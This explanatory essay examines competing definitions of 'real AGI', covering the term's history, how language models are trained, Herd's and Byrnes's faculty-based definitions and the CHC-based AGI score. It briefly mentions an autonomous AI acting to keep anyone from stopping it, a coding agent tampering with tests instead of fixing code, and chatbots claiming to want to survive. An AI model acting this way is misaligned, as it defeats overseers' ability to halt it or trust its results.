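# What "Real AGI" Means and Which Capabilities Would Mark It

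## The term AGI and how current language model systems work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly the breadth of ability that a human being has. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, such as a chess program that can beat any human player but can do nothing else. Researchers and companies have never agreed on how broad or how capable a system must be to count as AGI. For decades this disagreement made little practical difference, but it became important with the arrival of large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and then, after further training, answer questions and carry out tasks on almost any subject. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, or was about to, with the release of its model Astra. Others reply that Astra and its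 rivals are not "real AGI", though these critics often agree on little beyond the view that current LLM systems fall short.

### How the term arose

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about war that Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland, wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. In the abstract, Gubrud listed AGI alongside molecular-scale manufacturing as a technology whose consequences went far beyond anything in the Pentagon's plans. He defined it as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can take over wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. Such systems did not have to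 resemble the brain or be "conscious".

The term "AGI" in its present use comes from a search for a book title, which Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* recounts first-hand. In "2002 or so", Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this title too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense, as he told Luke Muehlhauser in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and would later co-found the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked it more than "strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term. Philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds, and its opposite, "weak AI",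 seemed an insult to the builders of a chess computer like Deep Blue.

Gubrud's earlier use of the term came to light only afterwards, around 2005 according to the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026; roughly, "GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?"). Goertzel dates his book with Pennachin, *Artificial General Intelligence*, to 2005, but Springer's record lists the hardcover as published on 30 November 2006 with a 2007 copyright, hence the usual citation. Most of the chapters date from 2002 and 2003. In the preface, Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that this body of work had never had a name and that "in this book we christen it", which suggests that they had not yet heard of Gubrud.

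*Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the editors' opening chapter, describes a program that solves complex problems in many domains and controls itself autonomously. An AGI of a roughly human kind should solve general problems as a person can, probably with special efficiency in some domains, and should use its general and specialised abilities together. It should also learn from its environment, from other systems and from teachers, and get better at new types of problem with experience. Learning from experience, which critics now say LLMs lack, was therefore part of the description from the start. Pennachin and Goertzel also conceded that human intelligence is "not all that general", since so much of it serves vision, movement and social life.

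The chapter does not specify what a system must do to count as AGI. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he wanted to keep the goal separate from any particular approach, so that researchers with incompatible methods could attend the same conferences. That was a sensible way to build a community of people who had been hiding their ambitions to protect their reputations, but it also allowed the meaning of the term AGI to change over time.

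Much of the drift in what AGI means comes from two neighbouring ideas, superintelligence and consciousness. Superintelligence means AI far above the human level, or in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's (1997) words an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", whereas on most accounts AGI only needs to be near the human level. Consciousness means having experiences, and AGI in Gubrud's sense could do every job on his list without having any. Musser points out that generality and level are separate scales. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate.

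### How developers build a language model

An LLM is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each small unit of the network influences the units after it. Developers start with weights that produce gibberish and improve them in stages.

The longest stage is pre-training, which consists of predicting text. The text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that really did come next, and shifts the weights slightly so that the right token becomes more probable. Written out, training lowers the average of

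$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$. The quantity is close to zero when the network gave the right token a high probability and grows large when it gave the right token almost none. The task sounds trivial, but a network cannot predict the next line of a legal contract or a chemistry lecture very well without picking up a good deal about law and chemistry. It takes an enormous amount of text. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

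The resulting base model only continues text. If given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Reinforcement learning also trains models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, a "chain of thought" in which the model can break a problem into parts and try alternatives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier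 gains came mostly from larger models and more data. Developers still use both stages of training. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as a product of pre-training on large and diverse datasets followed by "substantial post-training".

The weights normally stay fixed after the developer releases the model, which is why models have a knowledge cutoff. Anthropic gave January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 4.7, meaning its knowledge is most extensive and reliable for events up to that month. Information about later events has to reach the model some other way.

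### An assistant's first day, and a month later

Suppose a small import firm uses an assistant of this kind to enter suppliers' invoices into its accounts. When the assistant starts, its weights already contain a lot about bookkeeping but nothing about this firm, which has an unusual rule of booking freight charges under the date the goods arrive instead of the invoice date.

The firm uses the model through a layer of software called the harness (the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it "scaffolding"). The harness sends the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, along with the invoice and a list of tools the model may use, such as a search of the firm's email or a form in the accounting program. When the model requests a tool, the harness runs it and sends back the result. The model writes some reasoning, requests the next action, and so on until the invoice is in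 the books. A model that pursues a goal over many steps in this way is called an agent. The harness can matter nearly as much as the model. Huxiu reports that Astra's scores on the same set of problems could differ by 37 percentage points depending on the interface around the model.

All of this material, including the model's own reasoning, has to fit into the context window, which is the text and other data a model can consider at one time. Context windows have become large. A fact sheet on *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists one million tokens, enough for several long novels.

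On its first day, the assistant books a freight invoice under the printed date. The office manager types a correction, saying that freight goes under the arrival date. Her sentence is now part of the context window and affects every prediction that follows, and the assistant books the next two freight invoices correctly. This is in-context learning, which means adapting to information in the context window without any change to the weights. It can go well beyond following an instruction. According to Huxiu, when testers put Astra into unfamiliar puzzle games without telling it the rules, it developed its own shorthand for tracking the position and planning moves, but did not carry the shorthand over from one task to the next.

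A month later, another freight invoice arrives. The harness opens a new session with the standing instructions and the invoice in the context window. If nobody saved the manager's correction, the assistant will probably repeat the mistake. Its weights have not changed since the first morning and the input is similar, so there is no reason other than chance to expect a different output.

The firm could have kept the original session open, but only for a while. If the assistant's reading and reasoning came to 100,000 tokens a working day, a million-token context window would be full after two weeks. The harness would then have to drop the older material or replace it with a summary, which might not include the correction.

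The more common remedy is to store notes. Many harnesses give the agent a memory tool, and on the first day the assistant may have used it to write a line in a file saying to book freight under the arrival date. A month later, the harness finds the file and copies the line into the new context window. The assistant then enters the invoice correctly because, as on the first afternoon, the relevant sentence is in its context. The lesson persists only in the file, so it would be lost if the file were deleted, but another company's model could use it immediately if given the file. Notes can fail because the agent never wrote the line or the search misses it. The line may also be too narrow. For example, the new problem might concern customs duty, which the firm also books on arrival for the same reason, while the note mentions only freight.

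The correction could also reach the weights, but the process is slow and uncertain. Developers do update their models after release, partly through further fine-tuning, and Anthropic says that its training data may include feedback, bug reports and data that users have explicitly permitted it to use. According to the fact sheet on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic does not by default train on what customers send through its programming interface. Even if the manager sent her correction as feedback, it would be one sentence among trillions of tokens, and it would affect a later version of the model. The developer also would not want that version to learn her rule as a general truth, since the same weights serve thousands of other offices that book freight by the invoice date. A firm with access to a model's weights could change them by fine-tuning its own copy on its records. Correcting the assistant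 does not do this automatically, because somebody has to collect the examples and run the training.

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience during use, without the loss of earlier skills. In-context learning alone does not qualify because its gains do not last, and periodic retraining by the developer does not qualify because it happens outside of use. The definition mentions earlier skills because a neural network trained on new material tends to get worse at the old, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It is disputed whether a fixed model with a good enough file of notes has continual learning or only a substitute for it.

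### What the word "real" can claim

In Goertzel's discarded title, "real" meant general as opposed to narrow. People who now say a system isn't real AGI usually mean something else by the word, and their meanings can differ widely, as the example of the assistant at the import firm shows.

Some people who say current systems are not "real AGI" mean that the systems don't perform well enough. For example, an assistant might misfile one invoice in twenty where a good clerk misfiles one in two hundred. These critics will drop their objection when the system matches human performance across the range of tasks they think AGI has to cover. To get there, the system needs only more of what it already has, and measurement can settle the matter once people agree on what to measure.

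Others think current systems lack an ability that AGI requires, such as lasting learning from corrections. An assistant could become more accurate than a clerk and still retain nothing from the corrections it receives, so further gains in accuracy would not answer this objection. An exam taken in one sitting also cannot show whether a system learns from one month to the next, however hard the questions are.

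Even if the notes became so good that nobody at the firm could tell the assistant from a clerk who learns, someone could also deny that it is real AGI on the grounds that it is still a text predictor consulting a file, and that general intelligence requires a system built on other principles. The assistant's results on invoices can't directly refute this objection, because it is about how the assistant works. In practice, people who hold this view also tend to predict that a system of the wrong kind will eventually fail at something a person can do, and that prediction can be tested.

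The same fact can support all of these complaints, so it is easy to shift from one to another without noticing. For example, a mistake that recurs after a month counts as an error, is a sign that the model lacks lasting learning, and results from its fixed weights. If a note saved in a file prevents the mistake, the error count falls, but the weights stay the same, and it becomes debatable whether the system still lacks lasting learning.

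## Real AGI as a complete mind

One way to show what current systems lack is to list the abilities that make up a mind and check which are missing. Seth Herd's *"Real AGI"* (2024), a short LessWrong forum post, gives such a list. Herd says he spent about 23 years studying complex human thought with neural network models of the brain. He now works on AI alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to pursue the goals people want it to have. He kept seeing people use "AGI" for everything from existing LLMs to superintelligence, and he thought much of their apparent disagreement came from the word itself.

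His own definition is an acronym, "Reasoning, Reflective Entities with Autonomy and Learning". He also liked "full AGI" and "parahuman AGI" as names for the same thing. He later explained that he put the quotation marks in the title to show he was defining a term, not claiming to say what AGI "really" is.

### The five elements

Reasoning is slow, deliberate thought, which psychologists often call "System 2" to distinguish it from quick intuition. It lets a mind trade time for accuracy. A clerk who works out a currency conversion on paper takes longer than one who guesses, but is right more often.

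Reflection is thinking about one's own thinking. It helps to organise and improve thought, as when someone notices that they keep repeating the same line of reasoning. Herd adds that reflection also affects goals, because a system that can examine its own goals may settle on a stable version of them, which could be good or bad.

Autonomy means acting without close direction. An autonomous system has explicit goals, changes its strategy when circumstances change, and works out new subgoals for itself. If the import firm from earlier asked its assistant to put last quarter's accounts in order, the assistant would have to recognize that it first needed the missing customs forms, and find them. Herd points out, half-jokingly, that another useful subgoal for such a system is to make sure nobody stops it from pursuing its main goal. This is one reason he considers real AGI dangerous as well as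 useful.

Herd uses "learning" to mean continuous learning from ongoing experience. He chose the word "entities" to suggest a whole mind rather than part of one or a tool for thinking, and it adds no separate skill.

The list doesn't specify a level of skill. Taken literally, it would allow a system to have all five elements and still be a poor bookkeeper. Herd presumably has roughly human competence in mind, since he explains "parahuman" as having all the cognitive capacities that humans have. But his definition is mainly about what kind of mind a system has, which a high exam score would not show.

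### The argument from generality

Herd thinks that full generality "arguably" implies all five elements. He reasons that people can think about anything with some success, including their own thinking, so a fully general system must be capable of reflection. Reflection makes reasoning possible, because a mind that can consider its own steps of thought can choose which steps to take and how to combine them.

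"Anything" also includes topics absent from the training data, and a system has to learn while in use to think about those. Learning about a new topic usually means seeking out information, which takes goals and actions, so generality "almost requires" autonomy. Herd also suggests, more tentatively, that thinking may itself involve goal-directed "mental actions". A system with all these abilities would behave as one coherent, goal-directed whole, which is what he means by an entity.

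The step from thinking about new topics to continuous learning matters most for current systems, but it has a gap. In-context learning already lets a model think about subjects that weren't in its training data. To get from there to lasting learning, Herd must also assume that some subjects take more study than a context window can hold or a model can use well. This is plausible, since people take years to learn to think well about organic chemistry, but the conclusion then depends on how much context windows improve. The step to autonomy has a similar gap, because a system could rely on other people to bring it documents and run its experiments. Herd's "almost" seems to allow for this.

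The starting point is also open to dispute. Pennachin and Goertzel had already conceded that human intelligence is not all that general. Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, goes further, arguing that AGI is undefinable because it is unclear what "everything" would cover in a system that can do everything. Herd's premise is more modest, since "some success" at thinking about a topic falls well short of being able to do everything. But it leaves open how much success is enough, and current LLMs have at least some success with almost any topic that can be put into words.

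### Four kinds of learning

Herd says that humans have at least four types of continuous learning. When a commenter asked what he meant, he answered in a footnote and a draft in the comments, matching each type to something in an LLM agent.

| Kind of learning | What it does for a person | Herd's counterpart in an LLM agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Holds material for the task at hand | The context window |
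| Semantic memory and habit learning | Builds general knowledge and routines through repetition | Updates to the weights from experience |
| Episodic memory | Keeps a snapshot of a particular moment, often after one exposure | A searchable store of past text |
| Reward learning | Strengthens whatever led to reward, or to situations that predict it | Reinforcement learning during use, with feedback from people or from an AI |

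Suppose the office manager corrects a new human clerk about freight charges. The clerk holds what she said in working memory while fixing the invoice. A month later, the clerk may remember the conversation itself, which is episodic memory. After enough invoices, the clerk knows the rule as a fact about the firm, even if they have forgotten who explained it, which is semantic memory. Reward learning also makes the clerk quicker to check dates, because checking has prevented complaints before.

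A person can lose one of these kinds of learning and keep another. Herd notes that someone with dense amnesia, who can't form new memories of events, can still use new knowledge after a few repetitions. He thinks people also resemble LLMs in the limits of their working memory. In his view, both can take in a great deal but have trouble retrieving the right item, particularly when there are many similar ones. He says he knows less about the evidence for this in LLMs than in people.

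Herd wrote in 2024 that LLM agents had "one and a fraction" of the four types of memory. The one was the context window, and the fraction was presumably the text store, which he considered a poor implementation of episodic memory. Such a store represents each saved passage as a list of numbers and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the current query. This works well when the new case is worded like the old one, but less well when the wording doesn't show how they are related. The other two types would require training the system while it is in use, which developers didn't normally do.

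### Would the missing parts be easy to add?

Herd concluded that real AGI would probably come very soon after useful AI. The first of his two reasons was that the faculties strengthen one another. A system that learns can keep the results of demanding reasoning instead of repeating it, and can use learned strategies to reason more efficiently. He based this on more than two decades of studying the brain, where he thinks complex thought comes from several subsystems working together.

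The second reason is that each faculty should be relatively easy to add to an LLM, compared with developing the LLM itself. When a commenter said that integrating them all seemed much harder, Herd replied that the strengths of LLMs would handle most of the integration. OpenAI had just released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and Herd took it as a sign that reasoning had become straightforward once the underlying models were good enough. He saw reflection as just the system applying its intelligence to its own cognition, and doubted that it was a separate ability. LLMs could already choose subgoals and only had to get better at it.

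Another objection was that people are terrible at connecting AI subsystems by hand. The commenter who raised it thought the connections would have to be learned, and that a single system "trained in a somewhat clever way" might well reach AGI first. Herd, who had worked on two large projects that connected the parts of a cognitive architecture, agreed that it had been a nightmare. But he thought LLMs changed this, because a component with general intelligence can control the other components and interpret their outputs. A commenter who sided with Herd said people had once told him that it would take more than five years to get from language-only models to models that handle images, yet such models were common by 2024. The sceptic replied that predicting images is still a token prediction problem, and insisted that agency is more than "sequence prediction + a few hacks".

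Reasoning arrived quickly, but through training rather than as an add-on, so both sides were partly right. *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* (Herd, 2026) says that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning have largely eclipsed the earlier hand-built methods, in which software outside the model steered it through a fixed thinking strategy. This is close to what the sceptic expected, except that it happened sooner.

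Memory gives less support to the claim that adding faculties is easy. In 2024, Herd said that a better episodic memory was relatively straightforward, but he would not say how to build it because he did not want to speed up AI progress, so nobody could check the claim. He expected others to release something like it soon. Seven months later, in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) reported that he knew of no agent with long-term memory in which the agent itself decides what to learn, although the components existed. After looking into agent projects, he concluded that the agents were not competent enough to direct their own memory, so their developers did it for them. It seems that the dependence between faculties can also slow progress, since a weakness in one holds back another. Herd also mentions the opposite possibility, that progress could jump once enough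 of the pieces work together.

None of this refutes his forecast, which was loose. He said that five years, or until September 2029, was well within his timeline. He also agreed with the sceptic that LLM agents were not yet useful for anything in 2024, so what he expected "very soon" had not yet begun.

The last objection was to the name. One commenter found the definition coherent but advised Herd not to attach it to "AGI", which already had too many competing definitions. The commenter recommended following Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and AI analyst who had switched to "transformative AI", a term for AI defined by its effect on the world. Herd invited people to suggest better terms but never otherwise answered this directly. The objection seems right about the word, as "real AGI" has no single agreed meaning. Still, the list of faculties is useful under any name, because each item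 can be checked separately.

### Byrnes's version

Herd called his definition "highly similar" to one by Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher. A diagram in Byrnes's *“Artificial General Intelligence”: an extremely brief FAQ* (2024) contrasts AI as most people picture it with the future AGI that concerns him. His main example of the latter is an AI that, given some seed capital, could found a company as skilfully as the most competent remote-only human chief executive. You could run millions of copies at ten cents an hour each. Byrnes agrees that GPT-4 can't do any of these things and says he is describing future AI.

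A later revision, Byrnes's *What do I mean by artificial general intelligence*, contrasts AGI with today's AI. To make today's AI better at a task, developers have to gather data, build training environments and produce a new model. With AGI, they would need only one design, and copies of it could learn by themselves to do everything in the global economy, much as people with roughly the same brains as 100,000 years ago can learn to drive after a few hours of practice. Byrnes's *Response to Blake Richards* illustrates this generality with protein folding. If an AI as general as a very competent human were asked to predict how proteins fold and didn't know how, it would download AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for the purpose. If AlphaFold didn't exist, the AI would start reading textbooks and papers and set about inventing it.

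Autonomy and learning are central to both definitions, but Herd lists faculties inside the system, whereas Byrnes describes what a system could accomplish. Byrnes's standard is also much higher. His AGIs could do what took human societies thousands of years, such as inventing language and science from scratch. A system could have every faculty on Herd's list and still be far from able to do this. Herd considers LLM agents the most likely route to AGI, while Byrnes expects it to come from a different type of AI.

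A commenter on the FAQ doubted the diagram's division into two columns. The commenter argued that an LLM with longer context windows, better reasoning, more types of input and a robot body would gradually come to look like a new intelligent species, and that the point at which someone calls it an agent instead of a tool is subjective. Byrnes replied that the commenter wasn't his target audience, because a random person asked to imagine a better ChatGPT will describe one that makes fewer things up and writes better essays. That is a fair defence of the diagram as a teaching aid, but if the change is gradual, people can still reasonably disagree about which column a given system belongs in.

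### The elements in late 2026

*35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5*, a post from around GPT-5's launch in August 2025, admits how hard it is to apply such a list: "Current AIs aren't AGI. But I don't know why." It names memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight as candidates but calls them all debatable. The answer does seem to differ for each of Herd's elements.

Models can already reason. They routinely work through a problem at length before answering, which makes them more accurate. How well they manage this process, a skill that belongs to reflection, is still disputed.

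Herd has changed his mind about reflection. In 2024 he wondered if it deserved to count as a separate ability, but by February 2026 he suspected that metacognitive skills, which manage and evaluate one's own thinking, were a major part of what separates LLMs from human-level competence. Knowing how to check an argument doesn't ensure that one remembers to do it whenever it matters. He thinks people overlook these skills because practice has made them automatic. For the same reason, the skills leave few traces in text, so a model trained on text has less chance to learn them.

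The most direct evidence he cites is *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), in which Kargupta and colleagues compared people thinking aloud with the reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. The people spent much more of their time thinking about how to think. The models had many of the same habits but often failed to use them at the right moment. As problems became less structured, the models narrowed their range of strategies when they should have widened it, and they often repeated checks. Prompting a model to think in a way that suited the task sometimes improved its results a lot, but almost as often made them worse.

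Thinking aloud may be a poor record of human thought. A commenter on Herd's post noted that an LLM has to write a decision down to use it later, whereas a person can just act on it. This might partly explain why the human transcripts were shorter. It is a weaker explanation for why people showed more reflection, because silent thought would hide reflection too, so the true gap could be even larger.

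Other studies that Herd reviews suggest that models have information about their own errors but don't use it. Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of reasoning models and could detect, to a useful degree, whether an answer was correct. They used this signal to stop the model early, which saved computation without losing accuracy, but the signal carried over only partly from one topic to another. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) gave models questions that were unanswerable or lacked necessary details, in a test called AbstentionBench. Reasoning models were often worse than ordinary ones at declining to answer or asking for clarification. In some cases, a model's reasoning included doubts but its final answer was confident.

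Training can apparently narrow the gap. In their work on the Double-Checker method, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models tended to produce uninformative criticism of their own work and then repeat the same error. A modest amount of training on criticism, combined with structured rounds of revision, greatly improved their results on difficult mathematics. Socratic Self-Refine, a method from November 2025, improved even GPT-5's results on hard mathematics by using software to make it break its solution into questions and check each step. So GPT-5 could find errors that it did not look for unprompted.

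Evidence from 2025 therefore suggests that models can only partly reflect. Most of the models in these studies were open, and all are older than Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Herd suspects that newer models are somewhat better at reflecting but that many of the weaknesses persist.

Autonomy is also partial, and it has changed quickly. In April 2025, Herd found that agents could do little useful work unless developers had carefully designed or trained them for the task. On longer jobs they mostly worked straight through with little planning or checking, and he thought that losing track of completed subtasks might be holding them back. By 2026, choosing subgoals was no longer the obvious obstacle. For example, to play well in the puzzle games that came without rules, Astra almost certainly had to make it a subgoal to find out how each game worked.

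Whether agents choose good subgoals is less certain. Herd gives the example of a coding agent that decides to tamper with the tests instead of fixing the program. The agent is autonomous by the definition because it found a novel subgoal by itself, but it failed to notice that the subgoal conflicts with most of its instructions and training. With better reflection, it might have noticed. Time horizons describe how long agents can be left to work, but they measure reliability more than the ability to choose subgoals.

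Learning is the most disputed element. An agent's context window serves as its working memory. Agents also have partial episodic memory, and many can now write notes for themselves, which gives them a little of the self-direction that Herd found missing in 2025. The two kinds of memory that would change the weights during ordinary use are still mostly absent. Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, describes a growing sense that learning is one of the widest gaps between humans and AI.

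People disagree about how much the lack of continual learning matters. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic. In 2024, Herd argued that full generality requires learning during use, but in 2026 he was no longer sure that continual learning was necessary for human-level AGI. Both statements can be true if human-level AGI doesn't have to be fully general, but then a system could reach the human level without being real AGI in his sense.

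Entity is the hardest element to judge in an LLM agent, because Herd offers no test for it apart from the other four. If an entity is whatever has those four elements and behaves coherently as a result, current agents are partly entities. They tend to be coherent within a session but much less so across sessions, which only their notes connect. It is also unclear what the entity would be. The assistant at the import firm consists of weights shared with many other offices, a file of notes and some software, and the firm could replace any of these. Herd expects persistent memory to turn such tools into something more like evolving beings, whose beliefs and even values change with what they learn. He mentions reports of chatbots that claim to be self-aware and to want to survive, but he treats these as noisy early signals and had not examined them closely. A chatbot can make such a claim in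 a single conversation without having any stable goals.

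## Real AGI as human-level ability in every cognitive domain

Herd lists faculties but doesn't specify how good a system has to be at any of them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to specify both the faculties and the level. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and skill. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of LLMs, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human intelligence that the definition is based on.

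### From intelligence tests to an AGI score

That theory is called Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, after three psychologists. It draws on more than a century of research that gave people many short tests and looked at which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well at one puzzle about shapes usually do well at others, but less reliably do well at recalling lists of words, then the puzzles probably depend on one ability and word recall on another. Researchers find these groups of related tests with a statistical method called factor analysis. Almost all major clinical intelligence tests now follow CHC theory, at least implicitly.

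The theory has three levels: general intelligence, or *g*, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in McGrew's 2009 version, including smell, touch and bodily coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the physical ones because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors or limbs, and they group the rest into ten domains.

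Each domain is worth 10% of the total, split among the narrower abilities within it. In the reasoning domain, for example, induction is worth 4%, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe) 2% each, and planning and adaptation 1% each. A grader decides how much of each ability the system has and adds up the percentages to get an "AGI Score", where 100% means AGI.

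The framework describes tasks and gives examples but has no official set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. The lack of official questions makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the answers, and Hendrycks and colleagues also advise graders to rephrase questions. However, two careful graders can give the same system different scores.

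| Domain (10 points each) | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to understanding documents and writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems without relying only on learned habits | 0 | 7 |
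| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge fluently and without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding, reasoning about and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
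| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, with more than half of the gain in mathematics, reasoning and reading. In reasoning, it missed two of the four points for induction and the single point for adaptation, which is tested with a card-sorting task. The person taking the test must work out an unstated rule when told only whether each card was placed correctly. GPT-5's scores are very uneven, with full marks in two domains and zero in another, a pattern researchers call "jagged".

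The zero for long-term memory storage is the most important result for the debate about real AGI. The tests measure, for instance, whether a system can name a person it met yesterday, or format a balance sheet to a standard that someone explained earlier in the week. One item tests whether the system keeps applying a user's corrections over time without a reminder, which is almost exactly the import firm's problem with freight charges.

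A system can score zero on an ability it partly has. GPT-5 gets none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are made-up claims stated confidently, such as an account of Napoleon's campaign in South Africa, where he never fought. Yet GPT-5 gets many facts right, so the zero presumably means that it falls well short of the human standard. This coarse grading has little effect on a total score, but it matters a lot for some of the alternatives to a total.

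These scores are now dated. A year after GPT-5's launch, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still relies on the 2025 figures. In the early-2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 with a good harness would score higher, especially on memory, but "highly" doubted that it would reach 100% in every domain.

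It would still be hard to agree on a score for Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Agents that keep notes can pass some of the storage tests. A grader who counts the notes would award some points, while one who requires the learning to happen inside the model might award none. That choice changes the total by at most ten points, but it determines whether the system still lacks one ability entirely.

### Averages and weakest abilities

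A system could seem close to AGI with a score of 90% and still be unable to remember its work from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system with full marks in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage. They warn that the total score "could be misleading" and recommend publishing the full profile with it.

The ordinary average (the arithmetic mean) hides the gap because strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single score of zero makes this system's geometric mean zero.

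Neither answer seems right for a system that can do so much and yet has such a serious defect. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, therefore proposes to use a whole family of averages. For domain scores $s_1, \dots, s_{10}$, the family is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The number $p$ sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at $p=1$ and approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches zero. At $p=-1$ it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more, and as $p$ falls without limit the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati calculates $M_p$ for values of $p$ from $-1$ to $1$ and takes the average height of the resulting curve, called the AUC ("area under the curve"). A system with the same score in every domain has a flat curve and an AUC equal to its arithmetic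 mean. The more uneven the scores, the further the AUC falls below that mean.

On this measure, GPT-4 drops from an average of 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Fourati's average for GPT-5 is one percentage point higher than in the current version of *A Definition of AGI*.) Fourati also reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, even though the model scores zero in one domain. A single zero would normally make the geometric mean zero, but the calculation replaces every zero with a tiny positive number. The 16% therefore depends mostly on the number chosen, and would halve if that number were a thousand times smaller. The AUC is less sensitive to this choice and would still be about 22% with a true zero.

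Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% instead of zero on storage. Its ordinary average rises by three points, while its geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. If the geometric mean is a better guide to usefulness, developers should work on the weakest ability first. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to agree with this reasoning, since they compare a mind to an engine limited by its most defective part.

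Fourati supports the AUC by pointing out that GPT-5's AUC score of 24% is closer than its ordinary average of 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence, because the percentages measure different things and an easier set of puzzles would have matched the ordinary average just as well.

A more serious difficulty is that the weakest ability, and therefore any strict average, depends partly on where one draws the lines between abilities. McGrew's 2009 list has a single ability called "long-term storage and retrieval", which Hendrycks and colleagues split in two. The split makes sense for LLMs, which can recall a great deal from training but retain nothing from yesterday. But if GPT-5's scores for the two halves were merged, it would get 20% for memory and have no zeros, and the geometric mean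 of its nine remaining scores would be about 54%, with no change to GPT-5 itself. Splitting a domain can lower a score in the same way. Fourati finds that GPT-5's 70% for reasoning falls to 19% if one takes a weighted geometric mean of the abilities inside that domain, because it scores zero for adaptation.

An average also hides how a system fails within a domain. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) describes two systems with the same average, one of which fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. An employer would want to know which one they were getting. Dhar and colleagues suggest plotting success against difficulty, so that a reliable system can be recognized by its success at everything up to some level, followed by a decline.

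This affects claims about how close a system is to AGI, but not which systems qualify under the definition, since every average in Fourati's family reaches 100% only when every domain does. Reading 57% as "more than halfway there" assumes that the missing points are no harder to gain than the ones already gained, and the scores don't show whether that is true.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

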